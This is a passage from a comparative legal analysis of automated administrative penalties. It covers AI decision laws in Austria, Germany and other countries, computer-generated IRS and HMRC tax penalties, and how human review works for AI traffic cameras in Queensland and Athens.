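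The ordinary safeguards of the procedure act do not apply here. A person who receives a penal order can file the objection that the penal act already provides, and a human then has to conduct ordinary proceedings. An Austrian anonymous order cannot be appealed, but it lapses if nobody pays within four weeks, and an official then takes over the case because the authority must try to find the offender. In the Netherlands, by contrast, the fine grows if the recipient ignores the letter. Paying closes the case for good in Austria, which is attractive for the guilty but may also lead an innocent keeper to pay to avoid proceedings.

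The government considers these remedies equivalent to the two-week objection. The bar association was less convinced. The earlier draft had let people object in advance to having a machine decide their case, except in penal matters. The association saw no good reason for weaker protection where the state's interference is typically more severe. The government then ended the inconsistency by removing the advance objection from the bill for all cases.

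#### The objections in parliament, and the current status

The strongest criticism was that the bill leaves too much open. In its open letter *Digitalisierung mit Verantwortung, oder warum KI-Bescheide klare Grenzen brauchen* (2026), the digital rights group epicenter.works accepted automation for clearly defined, low-risk mass procedures based on rules. It objected that the bill excludes no sensitive fields, lets the administration choose which matters to automate, and does too little to distinguish fixed rules from large language models, which can invent plausible falsehoods. A few weeks earlier, the government's AI assistant, "ida", had described the serving vice-chancellor as a former member of the government and made up a minister. The group wanted a human to have the final say on any decision written by a language model. The bar association also asked who would be at fault, for the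 purposes of state liability, if no person had approved the decision.

Supporters answered partly by describing the law as more modest than it is. Muna Duzdar, a Social Democrat, told parliament that nobody was asking AI to handle cases independently, and Wolfgang Gerstl of the People's Party said that no decision would simply be left to an AI. Yet the notes explain at length how learned models can qualify. Jochen Danninger of the Economic Chamber expected faster handling of simple mass procedures, as APA-OTS's *WKÖ-Danninger* (2026) records. The impact assessment did not estimate these savings, because nobody yet knows which authorities will use the law. The only saving it did estimate was €98,600 to €116,000 a year from leaving the payment slip out of anonymous penal orders.

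In committee the opposition asked for improvements but did not reject the bill in principle, according to APA-OTS's *KI in der Verwaltung* (2026). The National Council passed it on 23 September 2026, with the three governing parties in favour and the Freedom Party and the Greens against, as Cornelißen reports in *Österreich erlaubt Bescheide ohne Menschen* (2026). The Federal Council, the chamber of the provinces, approved it on 8 October, according to APA-OTS's *KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026). The new rules take effect at the end of the day on which the law is published. Section 18(3) will still govern every matter that no regulation or statute has opened to automation, and an authority must complete its tests and its announcement before it issues its first automated notice.

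### Germany's line at discretion

Germany's general rule, section 35a of the federal Administrative Procedure Act (VwVfG), dates from 2017. It allows an authority to issue an administrative act entirely by automatic equipment if a legal provision permits this and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of judgment. A margin of judgment, unlike discretion, concerns whether the legal conditions are met, and courts accept the authority's assessment of this within limits. Examination grades are the usual example.

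Section 35a allows a fully automated decision only where another provision authorizes it, as German road traffic law does for registering a car online. A legislature can in principle also permit automated discretionary decisions in a special statute, since a later and more specific law takes precedence over a general one. The section therefore serves mainly as a warning to legislators and as the default rule for everyone else.

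Tax and social security have their own, looser rules. A tax office may issue a fully automated assessment unless there is reason for an official to deal with the case, for example because the taxpayer has written something in the free-text field of the return. Section 31a of Book X of the Social Code uses the same test for benefits. Neither rule repeats the exclusion of discretionary decisions, so the main question is whether anything in the case calls for human attention. This test is sensible, but the authority's software usually has to apply it.

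Section 35a of the VwVfG matters less for fines than for other burdensome measures, such as an order to pay a fee or the withdrawal of a permit. The VwVfG doesn't apply to the prosecution of regulatory offences, which include most speeding offences. A separate act governs those.

The German states have their own procedure acts, most of them close to the federal one, but Bavaria has now dropped the rule that discretionary decisions can't be automated. The Bayerische Staatszeitung reports that the state parliament passed a law allowing AI to make such decisions, in principle in all administrative procedures. Florian Herrmann, the minister who heads the state chancellery, named subsidies, procurement, admission to markets and simple building permits as the most useful first areas. He argued that AI bases decisions on broader knowledge, and that people also make decisions that fail in court.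 The Greens called the law a blank cheque. Horst Arnold, a Social Democrat, predicted a flood of lawsuits that would merely move the bureaucracy to the courts.

### Rules on how the system works

French law focuses less on the official's freedom than on the authority's control of the algorithm. In June 2018 the Constitutional Council reviewed a data protection law that allowed authorities to base individual decisions solely on an algorithm. More than sixty senators had challenged it, partly because they feared that self-learning algorithms would end up making the rules. In decision 2018-765 DC the Council upheld the law because it set conditions. The authority must state in the decision that it used an algorithm and explain the algorithm's main features on request. The algorithm must not use sensitive data. The authority may not rely solely on the algorithm again when it decides an appeal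 made to it.

In response to the senators' objection, the Council added that the authority must master the algorithm and its changes well enough to explain to the person affected, in detail and in an intelligible form, how it was applied to them. A decision therefore may not be based solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation.

This is narrower than a ban on machine learning, although it is often described as one. A model that is frozen after training does not revise its rules in use, and an authority could validate it before each update. The duty to give a detailed explanation is probably the harder obstacle. An authority can explain that a fine rose because of two earlier offences, but if it used a large neural network, it may be able to give only an approximate explanation. French law is also stricter than *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*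 on secrecy. The Constitutional Council held that an authority may not decide by an algorithm alone if a protected secret prevents it from disclosing how that algorithm works.

Finland's rules are stricter than France's. Since May 2023, its Administrative Procedure Act has allowed an authority to decide a matter automatically only if the case contains nothing that the authority judged in advance to need individual consideration, or if an official has already considered those points. The software must follow processing rules that people wrote in advance based on the law. This excludes machine-learned models, even ones that the authority has frozen and tested. People must generally be able to request a correction free of charge. Companion rules on information management require the authority to document the system, monitor its quality and adopt a formal decision before using it. Parliament's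 Constitutional Law Committee had objected to earlier, piecemeal bills, partly because it was unclear which official would be responsible for an automated decision.

Since July 2018, section 28 of Sweden's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed one official, several officials together or an automated process to take a decision. It does not exclude discretion or learned models and requires no test phase. Municipalities could not make full use of it at first because they could delegate decisions only to people, but parliament changed this in 2022 by amending the Local Government Act. Protection comes from the ordinary rules, such as the duty to give reasons and the right to appeal, which help someone who knows that something went wrong but don't require an authority to look for its own errors. Section 28 also lacks the safeguards that SCHUFA requires of a law authorising automation, so an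 authority that used a learned model for sanctions would need to find them in other legislation.

Article 41 of China's Administrative Penalty Law, in force since July 2021, regulates an earlier step, the use of evidence from automated equipment such as traffic cameras. Before using such equipment, the authority must have it reviewed legally and technically, place it reasonably, mark it clearly and publish its location. The authority must then examine whether each record is true, clear, complete and accurate, and may not use an unexamined record as evidence. It must also inform the person promptly and may not restrict the right to respond, even in disguised form. The article does not expressly require a person to carry out the examination, but Article 42 requires penalties to be imposed by qualified enforcement officers, at least two of them unless the law provides otherwise.

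The Chinese rule addresses errors that a check of the final decision tends to miss. A badly placed camera or a hidden sign can produce thousands of fines that look correct in the file, and an official who compares the photograph with the tariff will approve all of them. Among the other legal systems described here, only Austria's general procedure act requires a documented test before automation begins and continuing checks afterwards. That test covers the decision system more directly than the camera that feeds it.

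### Whether an authority can exercise discretion in advance

Germany draws the line at discretion. A legislature grants discretion because it can't foresee every case and wants someone to respond to the circumstances. A program with fixed criteria responds only to the facts its designers thought of. If the program imposes the sanction, nobody has considered the individual case, and the authority has failed to use the discretion the law gave it. German courts treat this failure as an error in its own right, even if a careful official might have reached the same result.

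A city might, for example, be allowed to fine a café between €100 and €500 for serving on its terrace after hours. Its software imposes €100 for a first offence, €250 for a second and €500 for a third. One evening a café owner keeps the terrace open because the police have closed the street after an accident and the guests can't leave. An official would probably not impose a fine. The software has no field for these circumstances, so it fines the owner €250 for a second offence.

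Defenders of automation reply that the city exercised its discretion when it adopted the scale. The Austrian notes rely on this argument, citing legal scholars who consider automated discretion possible if the authority can fix its use beforehand through regulations or internal instructions. The argument has considerable merit. Officials already work from penalty scales, often rigidly, so it is unfair to compare software with an ideal official who weighs every case individually. A published scale also treats similar cafés alike, and an owner can challenge it as a rule, which is much easier than proving that an inspector's bad mood affected a penalty.

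The reply is more convincing for the amount of a sanction than for the choice whether to impose one. The amount mostly depends on things an authority can list and record, such as earlier offences, the size of the business or the length of a delay. Reasons for letting someone off are far more varied, and they seldom appear in the file. For example, the Dutch vehicle authority could easily have written a rule exempting the keepers whose mopeds were lying in pieces in a shed, but its register did not record the mopeds' condition.

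Administrative lawyers faced this problem long before decisions were automated. In *British Oxygen v Board of Trade* (1970), the House of Lords allowed a ministry to follow a fixed policy on grants, provided the decision-maker didn't "shut his ears" to an applicant with something new to say. On this view, an authority may decide in advance how to use its discretion, as long as it can still make exceptions. A program can meet this condition if it detects when a person has raised something new and refers the case to an official who is free to depart from the policy.

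German law contains half of this solution. An authority that uses automatic equipment must take account of relevant facts a person reports, even if the automated procedure would not have picked them up. But section 28 of the VwVfG lets the authority skip the prior hearing when it uses such equipment to issue acts. This matters little for an application, because the applicant has filled in a form and had a chance to explain. A sanction usually begins with the authority, so without a hearing the café owner first learns of the case when the €250 fine arrives, and has to raise the exception afterwards. Austria makes this step about as easy as it can reasonably be by allowing people to object without giving reasons.

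Drawing the line at discretion can also make bound decisions seem safer to automate than they are. The Dutch *woonerf* fines followed a fixed tariff and were still wrong. Some bound decisions also depend on terms such as "good reason" or "serious", which leave no discretion in the German sense but still require someone to assess what happened. Finland's test suits these cases better, because it depends on whether the case calls for individual consideration, whatever the legal label. Its weakness is that the authority applies it in advance to types of cases, and has an interest in finding that few of them need an official.

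Language models can read a café owner's explanation about the accident and respond to it, so it is no longer true of every program that it can't consider the individual case. But an authority that uses a language model this way can't easily say that it exercised its discretion in advance, because it published no rule that determined the answer. With fixed rules, the authority can answer for the result, but unusual circumstances are left out. A language model may take them into account, but give them a weight that nobody at the authority chose. Bavaria has accepted that risk for discretionary decisions. Finland has ruled it out, and Austria lets ministers and authorities decide, one regulation at a time.

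## Tax penalties issued by computer

Tax offices have let computers impose penalties for decades. Penalties for late filing and late payment suit automation because the breach is a missed date, the amount follows a formula, and the tax office already has the data. When the US Congress tightened the rules on tax penalties in 1998, it made an exception for those calculated by computer, so the practice was already familiar. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, stated in 2019 that it had used automated processes for many years because individual decisions would be impractical or unnecessary. The Court of Appeal quoted this statement in *Peter Marano v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2024), a judgment on whether such penalties are valid.

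Unlike the fraud penalty in De Bellis's hypothetical tax case, a late-filing penalty is easy to give reasons for, because it rests on a date that the taxpayer can check. Disputes about these penalties have therefore often been about procedure, particularly whether an official must approve or issue them.

### From the deadline to the notice

Suppose an American taxpayer owes $3,000 for 2025, has no extension, and files and pays on 1 June 2026. The deadline was 15 April, so the return is about a month and a half late, which the law counts as two months. The late-filing penalty is 5% of the unpaid tax per month and the late-payment penalty is 0.5%, but when both apply, the late-payment penalty is subtracted from the late-filing penalty. The computer charges $270 for filing late (4.5% for each of two months) and $30 for paying late, plus interest. It needs only the due date, the filing date and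 the payment record, which the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, already has on file.

Companies receive these penalties too, sometimes when they owe no tax. The U.S. Tax Court's *ATL & Sons Holdings, Inc. v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2019) concerned a small company whose two shareholders, a married couple, owed the tax on its profits. They had obtained an extension for their personal return and mistakenly believed it also covered the company's return, which the company filed on 13 September 2013, almost six months late. The penalty was then $195 per shareholder for each month or part of a month, so the computer multiplied $195 by two shareholders and six months and assessed $2,340. The rate has since risen with inflation, but the calculation is the same.

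### When an American penalty needs a supervisor

Section 6751(b) of the Internal Revenue Code forbids the IRS to assess a penalty (formally record it as a debt) unless the immediate supervisor of the person who first determined it has personally approved it in writing. Congress added the rule in 1998 because it feared that IRS employees were threatening people with unjustified penalties to make them settle. The Senate's report said penalties should not serve "as a bargaining chip". A court brief published by Tax Notes quotes Senator Roth explaining that the rule required management to approve "non-computer determined penalties".

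The Taxpayer Advocate Service (2024), an independent office within the IRS, describes two groups of exceptions. The first is a list of penalties, including those for filing late, paying late and paying too little estimated tax. These never need a supervisor's approval, even if an employee calculates them by hand. The second covers any other penalty "automatically calculated through electronic means". ATL's penalty was not on the list, but the Tax Court held that it belonged to the second group because a computer had generated it.

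Section 6751(b) is almost the reverse of Article 22 of the GDPR, because it requires a second person's approval when an employee proposes a penalty but not when a program does. Congress was worried about employees using penalties to pressure taxpayers into settling, so it makes sense that the rule exempts programs. But a rule against that abuse doesn't necessarily protect taxpayers from mistakes, which programs can also make.

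#### Chai and Graev

The approval rule helped taxpayers little as long as they could not rely on it in the U.S. Tax Court, which hears many disputes before the IRS assesses any tax or penalty. Lawrence and Lorna Graev tried to use the rule there after the IRS rejected their deductions for charitable gifts. In November 2016 the court ruled that their argument was premature because the IRS had not yet assessed the penalty.

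Four months later the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, took the opposite view. According to Justia's *Chai v. Commissioner* (2017), it held that the IRS must obtain a supervisor's written approval of a penalty no later than the day it issues the notice of deficiency, the letter that a taxpayer can challenge in the Tax Court. A supervisor who signs after a court has upheld the penalty no longer has a choice. Chai admitted that a disputed payment of $2 million was taxable, but the court still overturned his penalty because the IRS had not shown that anyone approved it.

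The Tax Court reconsidered the Graevs' case and changed its position in December 2017. The IRS now generally has to produce evidence of the approval as part of its own case when it penalises an individual, but a company has to raise any lack of approval itself.

#### Walquist and the computer exception

These rulings made it much more important to know which penalties were exempt. The Tax Court addressed this in *Walquist*, reproduced in Tax Notes' *Tax Court Upholds Deficiencies, Imposes Frivolous Argument Penalty* (2019). Craig and Maria Walquist had left $1,215 of unemployment benefit off their 2014 return and claimed an invented deduction of $87,648, on the theory that US currency is not lawful money.

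A computer program compared the Walquists' tax return with a report from the state of Minnesota and found that income was missing. On 26 July 2017 the program sent the couple a letter proposing $13,832 in extra tax and a penalty of 20% of that sum. The law imposes this penalty when a person understates their tax by more than $5,000 or 10% of the correct tax, whichever is greater, so the program could check whether the penalty applied and calculate the amount. An examiner would have looked at a reply, but the Walquists didn't send one. On 30 August the program issued the notice of deficiency without a human examiner having reviewed the penalty.

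The court held that the penalty did not need a supervisor's approval. A program had determined it by applying a formula, which is what the exception describes, and a penalty no human had seen could hardly be used as a bargaining chip. The court added that it was difficult to think of a penalty that would qualify if this one did not.

The IRS's computer calculated the Walquists' tax and a penalty of $2,766. In its answer to the court, the IRS conceded part of the tax, which reduced the penalty to $2,444. The court fined the Walquists another $12,500 for frivolous arguments.

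#### The 2024 regulations

The IRS's *Rules for Supervisory Approval of Penalties* (2024) set a general test for whether a penalty assessed on or after 23 December 2024 counts as automatically calculated. A penalty qualifies if an IRS program generates the notice that proposes it. If the taxpayer challenges the penalty or the underlying tax, and an employee considers the challenge before the IRS assesses the penalty or issues the notice of deficiency, the penalty no longer qualifies and a supervisor has to approve it.

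A reply that only asks for more time is not enough to require human approval. In one of the regulation's examples, a program finds income missing from a return and proposes a penalty. The taxpayer gets an extension but never sends an explanation, so the program issues the notice of deficiency and nobody has to approve it.

A person commenting on the draft pointed out that if a taxpayer objects and the IRS ignores the letter, the penalty is still exempt from supervisory approval, because no employee has considered the objection. The IRS replied that its policy of considering taxpayers' evidence fully and fairly should prevent this. It also argued that approval would be impossible in such a case, because no employee would be involved whose supervisor could give it. That follows from the wording of the statute, but it means that an authority can avoid the approval requirement by ignoring taxpayers'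 letters.

The same 20% penalty can require a supervisor's signature in one case and no human involvement in another. In *Computer Sciences Corporation* (2025), a U.S. Tax Court case, an IRS agent proposed the penalty against a technology company that had claimed a $651.2 million capital loss. The penalty came to about $45.6 million, and the agent's supervisor approved it on four documents.

The company argued that the supervisor had signed without a meaningful review. A worksheet had directed the agent to skip the question of whether the company had a reasonable basis for its tax treatment, because the company had not used one of two disclosure forms. The court held that the statute requires only written approval, and that judges do not examine how much time or effort the supervisor spent. It also found that this supervisor had engaged with the case, since he had met the company's representatives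 and made notes of their argument before approving the penalty again.

The American rule thus requires human sign-off but doesn't distinguish a careful review from a nominal one. It can still be useful, because a supervisor who has to sign a penalty may refuse an obviously abusive one, and a missing signature is easy to prove. But the difference in protection between a penalty proposed by an agent and one generated by a program may be smaller than it looks.

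The rule on when a supervisor must approve a penalty weakens the safeguard further. The Tax Court had required approval before the first formal letter threatening a penalty, but several appeals courts rejected that requirement because they found no basis for it in the statute. Under the regulations, an agent can propose a penalty, the taxpayer can agree to it, and the supervisor can sign afterwards, as long as the IRS has not yet assessed it. The IRS defends this by noting that no court has found that an employee used a penalty as a bargaining chip. That is some evidence that the problem is rare, but taxpayers who settle under pressure don't usually go to court over it.

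The Supreme Court declined to settle the matter in April 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Supreme Court Passes on Case Challenging IRS Penalty Approval*, 2026). The House had passed a bill in December 2025 that would require approval before an employee sends any written communication about a penalty (Leddy, *House Passes Two Taxpayer Protection Bills*).

#### Penalties that depend on a state of mind

The exception to supervisory approval is easiest to defend when the penalty depends only on dates and amounts. In *Piper Trucking* (2023), however, the Tax Court applied it to a company penalised for "intentional disregard" of its duty to file wage statements. Parker Tax Publishing's *No Supervisory Approval Needed for Assessment of Penalties Under Sec. 6721(e)* (2023) explains that the penalty was exempt because an IRS program for checking wage reports had assessed it. The law professor Camp (2023) called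 the case's lesson "surprisingly nuanced" in *Lesson From The Tax Court*.

A program can establish that a wage statement is missing, but it can only infer that the employer meant to disregard the rules. An employer who doesn't answer a letter may be ignoring it deliberately, or the letter may have gone to an old address. The Taxpayer Advocate Service makes a similar point about negligence and argues that a supervisor should always have to approve negligence penalties. Whether a penalty requires a judgment about the taxpayer's conduct is a better test for requiring approval than whether a computer produced the notice, because someone has to make that judgment however the case began.

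### The officer behind a British notice

In Britain the dispute began one step before the penalty, with the notice requiring a person to file a return. Nobody has to file without such a notice, so if the notice is invalid, the late-filing penalty is too. Under section 8 of the Taxes Management Act 1970, "an officer of the Board" gives the notice. But HMRC's computers sent these notices in bulk, and a series of taxpayers asked tribunals to cancel their penalties because no officer had been involved.

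In *Rogers and Shaw* (2019), the Upper Tribunal held that the notice did not have to name an officer, but HMRC had to have sent it under an officer's authority. If a taxpayer disputed this, HMRC had to prove it. That could be difficult when the process had run automatically for years, because the records mostly showed what a computer had sent.

The government decided to change the law. The Treasury minister told the committee considering the bill that the 1970 act was designed for a manual, paper-based system (Norman 2020, *HMRC*). Section 103 of the Finance Act 2020 provides that HMRC may do anything an officer of HMRC may do under tax law, "whether by means involving the use of a computer or otherwise", and with the same effect. The section works much like the Australian deeming clauses, except that it attributes the act to the department as a whole.

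Section 103 is treated as always having been in force, except for taxpayers who had won on this point before 11 March 2020 and whose victory still stood on that date. The minister described the change as a clarification that would create no new charges. HMRC also said it wanted to protect revenue already collected.

Peter Marano received a notice to file a tax return in April 2013 and missed the deadline of 31 January 2014. HMRC issued a £100 penalty in February and others in August. In March 2017 it assessed him for £5,744,219 in tax, and six days later its system added two penalties of 5% each, a total of £574,422. The evidence that HMRC had issued all of these properly was largely microfiche records and a screenshot.

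The first tribunal inferred that officers must have authorised the program. It reasoned that the alternatives were that someone had hacked HMRC's computers or that an artificial intelligence was running them in 2013, and that neither was credible. The Upper Tribunal called this speculation. HMRC had not shown whose computers produced the notices, and evidence in *Rogers and Shaw* had revealed that HMRC outsourced some of this work. Marano would have won on that point, but section 103 had since come into force, and the Upper Tribunal held that HMRC now had to prove only that the notices were its own.

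The Court of Appeal agreed in July 2024. It pointed out that the exception for people who had already won would serve no purpose if HMRC still had to prove that an officer was involved. The result is sensible for a £100 penalty, because calling a witness about the programming each time would be absurd. The retrospective effect is harder to accept, because it took a good argument away from people whose appeals were still pending.

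The court also said that section 103 "is not intended to authorise the use of artificial intelligence". This remark was not necessary to decide the case, and the section contains no such limit. The judges also did not decide whether the section would allow a process with no human involvement. If HMRC let a machine-learning model impose penalties, a taxpayer could rely on the court's remark, while HMRC could rely on the broad words "anything capable of being done by an officer".

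### Excuses and appeals

The computer issues a penalty without checking whether the taxpayer had an excuse. A human usually becomes involved when the taxpayer asks for the penalty to be cancelled. British law allows cancellation for a "reasonable excuse", such as a serious illness at the time of the deadline. The taxpayer appeals to HMRC first and can then go to a tribunal. The American equivalent is "reasonable cause", which generally means that the taxpayer took ordinary care and still could not file on time.

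ATL's case shows how late human review can come. The IRS assessed the penalty in November 2013 and applied $394 of a later overpayment to it in April 2015. By the U.S. Tax Court's account, no official considered ATL's excuse until 2016, after the IRS had threatened to seize property for the rest. ATL argued that its lateness had harmed nobody, since its only shareholders knew the company's finances. The court rejected this argument because the law does not require harm. ATL also said the IRS had dropped a penalty for the following year on nearly the same facts. The court accepted this for the sake of argument but held that each tax year must be considered separately. Human review can therefore lead to different outcomes in similar cases.

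It also helps only those who ask. The IRS long offered to cancel certain penalties for people who had complied in the previous three years, but only if they requested it. Erin Collins, the National Taxpayer Advocate, said that about a million eligible taxpayers a year did not receive this relief, most of them on lower incomes (Bloomberg Law, *IRS to Provide Automatic Penalty Relief Next Filing Season*, 2025). Her figure shows how many penalties can stand because nobody asked for relief, though it doesn't measure how often the IRS accepts an excuse.

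The IRS (2026) has responded by automating the relief. Under a programme announced in July 2026, its system checks whether a taxpayer filed and paid on time in the three previous years and, if so, does not assess the penalty. With a clean record, the taxpayer in the earlier example would avoid the whole $300. Someone whose return the IRS processed before the programme began would still have to request relief. The IRS's *Automatic Exemption from Penalty* (2026) limits the relief to certain penalties for late filing, payment and deposits, and excludes penalties for inaccurate returns. The relief also covers some business and employment returns, according to the National Law Review's *Latest Tax Updates* (2026).

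Automatic relief will probably help people with a clean record more than a right to human review would, because they don't have to know that the relief exists. It cannot help someone who was late two years ago and in hospital at this year's deadline. That person still has to explain what happened and ask the IRS to review the penalty.

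## Traffic fines from cameras

A camera fine starts with an event on the road, whereas a late-filing penalty is based on dates that the tax office already holds. The authority issuing a camera fine therefore has to measure a speed, read a number plate and find someone to fine before it can apply the tariff. An official who checks the photograph can catch some of the errors in these steps, but others are not visible in the photograph.

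### How a passing car becomes a fine

Many speed cameras use radar. The device sends out a radio wave of known frequency, which returns from a moving car at a slightly different frequency. For a car driving straight towards the camera, the difference is 2vf/c, where v is the car's speed, f the original frequency and c the speed of light. At 24.11 gigahertz, a car doing 50 km/h shifts the frequency by about 2,200 hertz, and the device converts that shift into a speed. If the device transmits at a different frequency from the one used in its calculation, every reading is off by the same percentage.

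Calibration is meant to catch this kind of fault. A certificate that the manufacturer Sensys Gatso (2026) issued for a British camera records the radar frequency and compares the camera's readings with five test speeds between 18 and 149 mph, allowing an error of 1 mph at each. Cameras of this type take two photographs half a second apart, and the certificate also covers this timing, allowing an error of 5 milliseconds. A car doing 30 mph travels about 6.7 metres in half a second, so if the road has painted marks at known distances, a person can use the photographs to roughly check the radar's result.

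Average-speed cameras record a car's number plate and the time at two points a known distance apart, and software divides the distance by the time between the two records. A car that covers 2 kilometres in 72 seconds has averaged 100 km/h. If one camera's clock is two seconds off, the software calculates about 103 km/h or 97 km/h instead, and the error is not visible in either photograph.

Software finds the plate in the photograph and converts it into text. Dirt, a dent or similar characters such as 8 and B can produce a number that belongs to somebody else's car. The vehicle register supplies the owner's name and address, and often the make and colour of the car, which a reviewer can easily compare with the photograph. If the photograph shows a white van and the register describes a red hatchback, either the software misread the plate or someone copied it. This comparison won't reveal a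 plate copied from an identical car.

After any check of the image, the authority posts a notice to the owner, who pays or objects. Countries differ in how easy it is to object. Unlike a Dutch owner, a French owner must usually deposit the amount of a camera fine before contesting it, unless the owner names another driver or reports the car stolen.

### Why the owner pays

A photograph of a number plate identifies a car, but if the law punishes the driver, people still have to establish who was driving, which is slow work.

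Germany punishes the driver for speeding. Its cameras photograph the driver's face through the windscreen, and the authority writes to the owner to ask who was driving. If the owner doesn't answer, officials may compare the picture with the owner's passport photograph or visit the owner's address. Owners don't have to incriminate themselves or close relatives. If the authority can't identify the driver in time, it has to drop the case, but it can order the owner to keep a log of who uses the car in future.

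Britain also punishes the driver, but requires the vehicle's registered keeper to identify them. Under section 172 of the Road Traffic Act 1988, a keeper who fails to tell the police who was driving risks a fine of up to £1,000 and six penalty points. In *O'Halloran and Francis v United Kingdom* (2007), the European Court of Human Rights rejected the argument that this duty breached the right to silence. The police still need a reply from the keeper before they can penalise the driver.

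Owner liability removes the need to identify the driver. The Dutch traffic-fines act lets the authority fine the registered keeper if it can't immediately establish who was driving, so it can simply look up the keeper in a register. Software can do that millions of times a year at almost no cost. New York's law on red-light cameras also makes the owner liable, for up to $50.

One objection to fining a vehicle's owner is that it punishes people for what others did. A Dutch owner raised this in *Falk v the Netherlands* (2004), after he was fined for an offence at a pedestrian crossing that he said someone else had committed. The European Court of Human Rights found no breach of the presumption of innocence, partly because he could put his defence to a court with full power to review the fine. The French Constitutional Council had reached a similar conclusion in 1999, allowing a presumption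 of guilt for minor offences if the accused can rebut it, the law respects the rights of the defence, and the facts make it reasonably likely that the accused was responsible.

Legislatures have often limited the punishment in exchange for holding vehicle owners liable. A New York red-light camera fine doesn't count as a conviction and adds no points to the owner's driving record. In France, an owner who shows that someone else was driving, but won't say who, may have to pay but loses no points. An owner who simply pays the notice accepts the offence and can lose points. The compromise makes sense for a small fixed sum, since owners have some control over who borrows their cars. It also means that a rich owner can keep incurring fines without risking a licence.

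The Dutch rule on owner liability is strict, since even a signed statement from the actual driver may not release the owner from the fine. This is tolerable while the owner can ask the driver for the money, but harder to defend once late-payment increases have tripled the fine.

### Who has to look at the photograph

Dutch law requires the least human involvement. Given the Supreme Court's 2016 ruling and the Dutch exception to Article 22 of the GDPR, the authorities could probably issue camera fines fully automatically. CJIB officers still examine every speeding photograph, which is more than data protection law requires.

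France sends offences recorded by traffic cameras to a national processing centre in Rennes. Software there reads the plates and searches the vehicle register, and an officer validates each offence before the notice goes out. This validation turns the camera's record into an official report, which French courts generally accept as true unless the accused disproves it with written evidence or witnesses. The officer's validation therefore gives the record evidential weight as well as checking its accuracy.

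American states tend to treat the person who reviews the images as a kind of witness. Under New York's red-light law, a city technician inspects the images and swears to or affirms a certificate. The certificate is prima facie evidence, so it proves the facts it contains unless the owner shows otherwise. The technician doesn't normally have to appear at a hearing. Under Virginia's speed-camera law, a law-enforcement officer has the same role.

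A technician can swear from a photograph that a car crossed the line while the light was red. A speed camera's photograph shows only a car with a number printed next to it, so the technician can't verify the speed from the image. New York's speed camera law therefore requires the operator to test the machine and sign a log each day, and an independent laboratory to check its calibration every year.

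These laws require a person to review citations but specify very little about how. *Virginia's New AI Traffic Cameras Are Already Frustrating Local Residents* (Hawkins, 2026) describes a Virginia law that has allowed local governments to use AI cameras at stop signs and crosswalks since July 2026. The president of Obvio, the company that makes the cameras, said that law enforcement must approve each citation, but didn't explain the procedure. One driver who had received several tickets had to send a written statement to the company, which then removed three of them. If police officers had approved those three, their review missed something that the driver's statement revealed. It is also odd for the company that owns the cameras to be the one that cancels a public penalty.

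### Cameras that recognise phones and seat belts

A phone-detection camera relies on a learned model rather than a measurement. The model scores how closely each photograph resembles one of a driver holding a phone. The operator sets the score above which a photograph goes to a human reviewer. A lower threshold misses fewer offenders but sends reviewers many more photographs of innocent drivers.

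The Australian state of Queensland has used AI traffic cameras since July 2021, with technology from the company Acusensus, according to iTnews' *Qld AI traffic cameras flagged over missing ethical checks*. The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) gives unusually detailed figures for 2024, including the number of cases at each stage, from nine portable devices and twelve fixed lanes.

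| Stage | Cases in 2024 | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Assessed by the AI | 208.4 million | – |
| Checked by the supplier's staff | 2.7 million | 1.3% |
| Checked by the state revenue office | 137,000 | about 5% |
| Fines issued | 114,000 | about 83% |

The first figure is a count of assessments, so one photograph can be counted twice, once for phone use and once for seat belt use. The software discards nearly 99% of these assessments. An employee of the supplier then looks at each remaining photograph, which the system has cropped to hide details that could identify people. Two people at the revenue office examine the photographs that are left and decide whether to issue a fine. Anyone who receives a fine can contest it in court.

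The supplier's staff rejected about 95% of what the software flagged, so a flag on its own is very weak evidence. If Queensland had fined everyone the software flagged, it would have sent something like 2.7 million notices instead of 114,000. Not all of the rejected flags were mistakes by the AI in the ordinary sense, because the system is designed to pass on a wide selection. The auditors noted that this lets people check more of its results while its accuracy improves.

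Most of that protection comes from employees of a private company, with whom drivers have no contact. The revenue office's staff still rejected about 23,000 of the 137,000 cases that reached them, or one in six, which suggests that they don't just approve what the supplier sends. It is harder to say how many wrong fines passed every check. The 114,000 fines issued include some that the office later withdrew. The transport department also checks every week whether the software agrees with human assessments, but this can't reveal errors that the humans make too. The Queensland Audit Office found that the department had not carried out a full ethical risk assessment, and told it to examine how well its safeguards work, including human review.

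#### The empty seats in Athens

*AI Cameras Fined Empty Seats For Not Wearing Seatbelts* (Pappas, Carscoops, June 2026) reports leaked figures from the first months of a camera pilot in Athens. The cameras flagged about 13,000 offences in April and May. Police officers had reviewed 5,500 of them and upheld only 400.

Headlines based on these figures reported a success rate of 3%, which is misleading because it divides the 400 upheld cases by all 13,000, including 7,500 that nobody had yet reviewed. Of the 5,100 cases that officers rejected, 3,800 were speeding cases based on average speed, a method for which Greece had no legal framework. The cameras may have measured those speeds correctly. Of the other 1,700 reviewed cases, officers upheld 400, or slightly under a quarter, and rejected 1,300 involving phones, seat belts and similar offences.

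The errors in this last group were often obvious. The software mistook dark objects for phones, and vaping or changing gear for texting. It missed seat belts worn over dark shirts. In several cases it flagged an unbelted passenger when the front passenger seat was empty.

It is uncertain whether anyone had to pay for an empty seat. Carscoops reports automated notices and drivers fined over dark shirts, but also describes officers who filter out false detections before the real tickets go out. The officers may have stopped these cases, so that the software only wasted their time. If the notices reached drivers, either nobody checked them first or somebody approved a fine for an empty seat. The leak also doesn't fit the government's account, in which the authorities confirmed 2,453 citations between late March and late May. Drivers objected to 420 of those, and the state accepted 52 objections,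 mostly because of medical emergencies.

The government presented the 12% success rate of objections as proof that the system was reliable, but it is weak evidence because it covers only people whose cases had already passed the police check and who chose to object. Reviewers also would not normally see a medical emergency in the photograph, so the successful objections mostly concern a different problem from the false detections.

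Bus lanes raise this problem of context more often. The Athens cameras log every car that enters a bus or emergency lane, whatever the reason. A driver who moves over for an ambulance or follows a police officer's hand signal has done nothing wrong. A video of the preceding twenty seconds might show the ambulance, but a single frame of the car in the lane probably won't. The reviewer also has to know whether the lane was reserved for buses at that place and time. If the system's map is wrong, a legally parked car can appear to be breaking the rules.

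### The British motorway cameras

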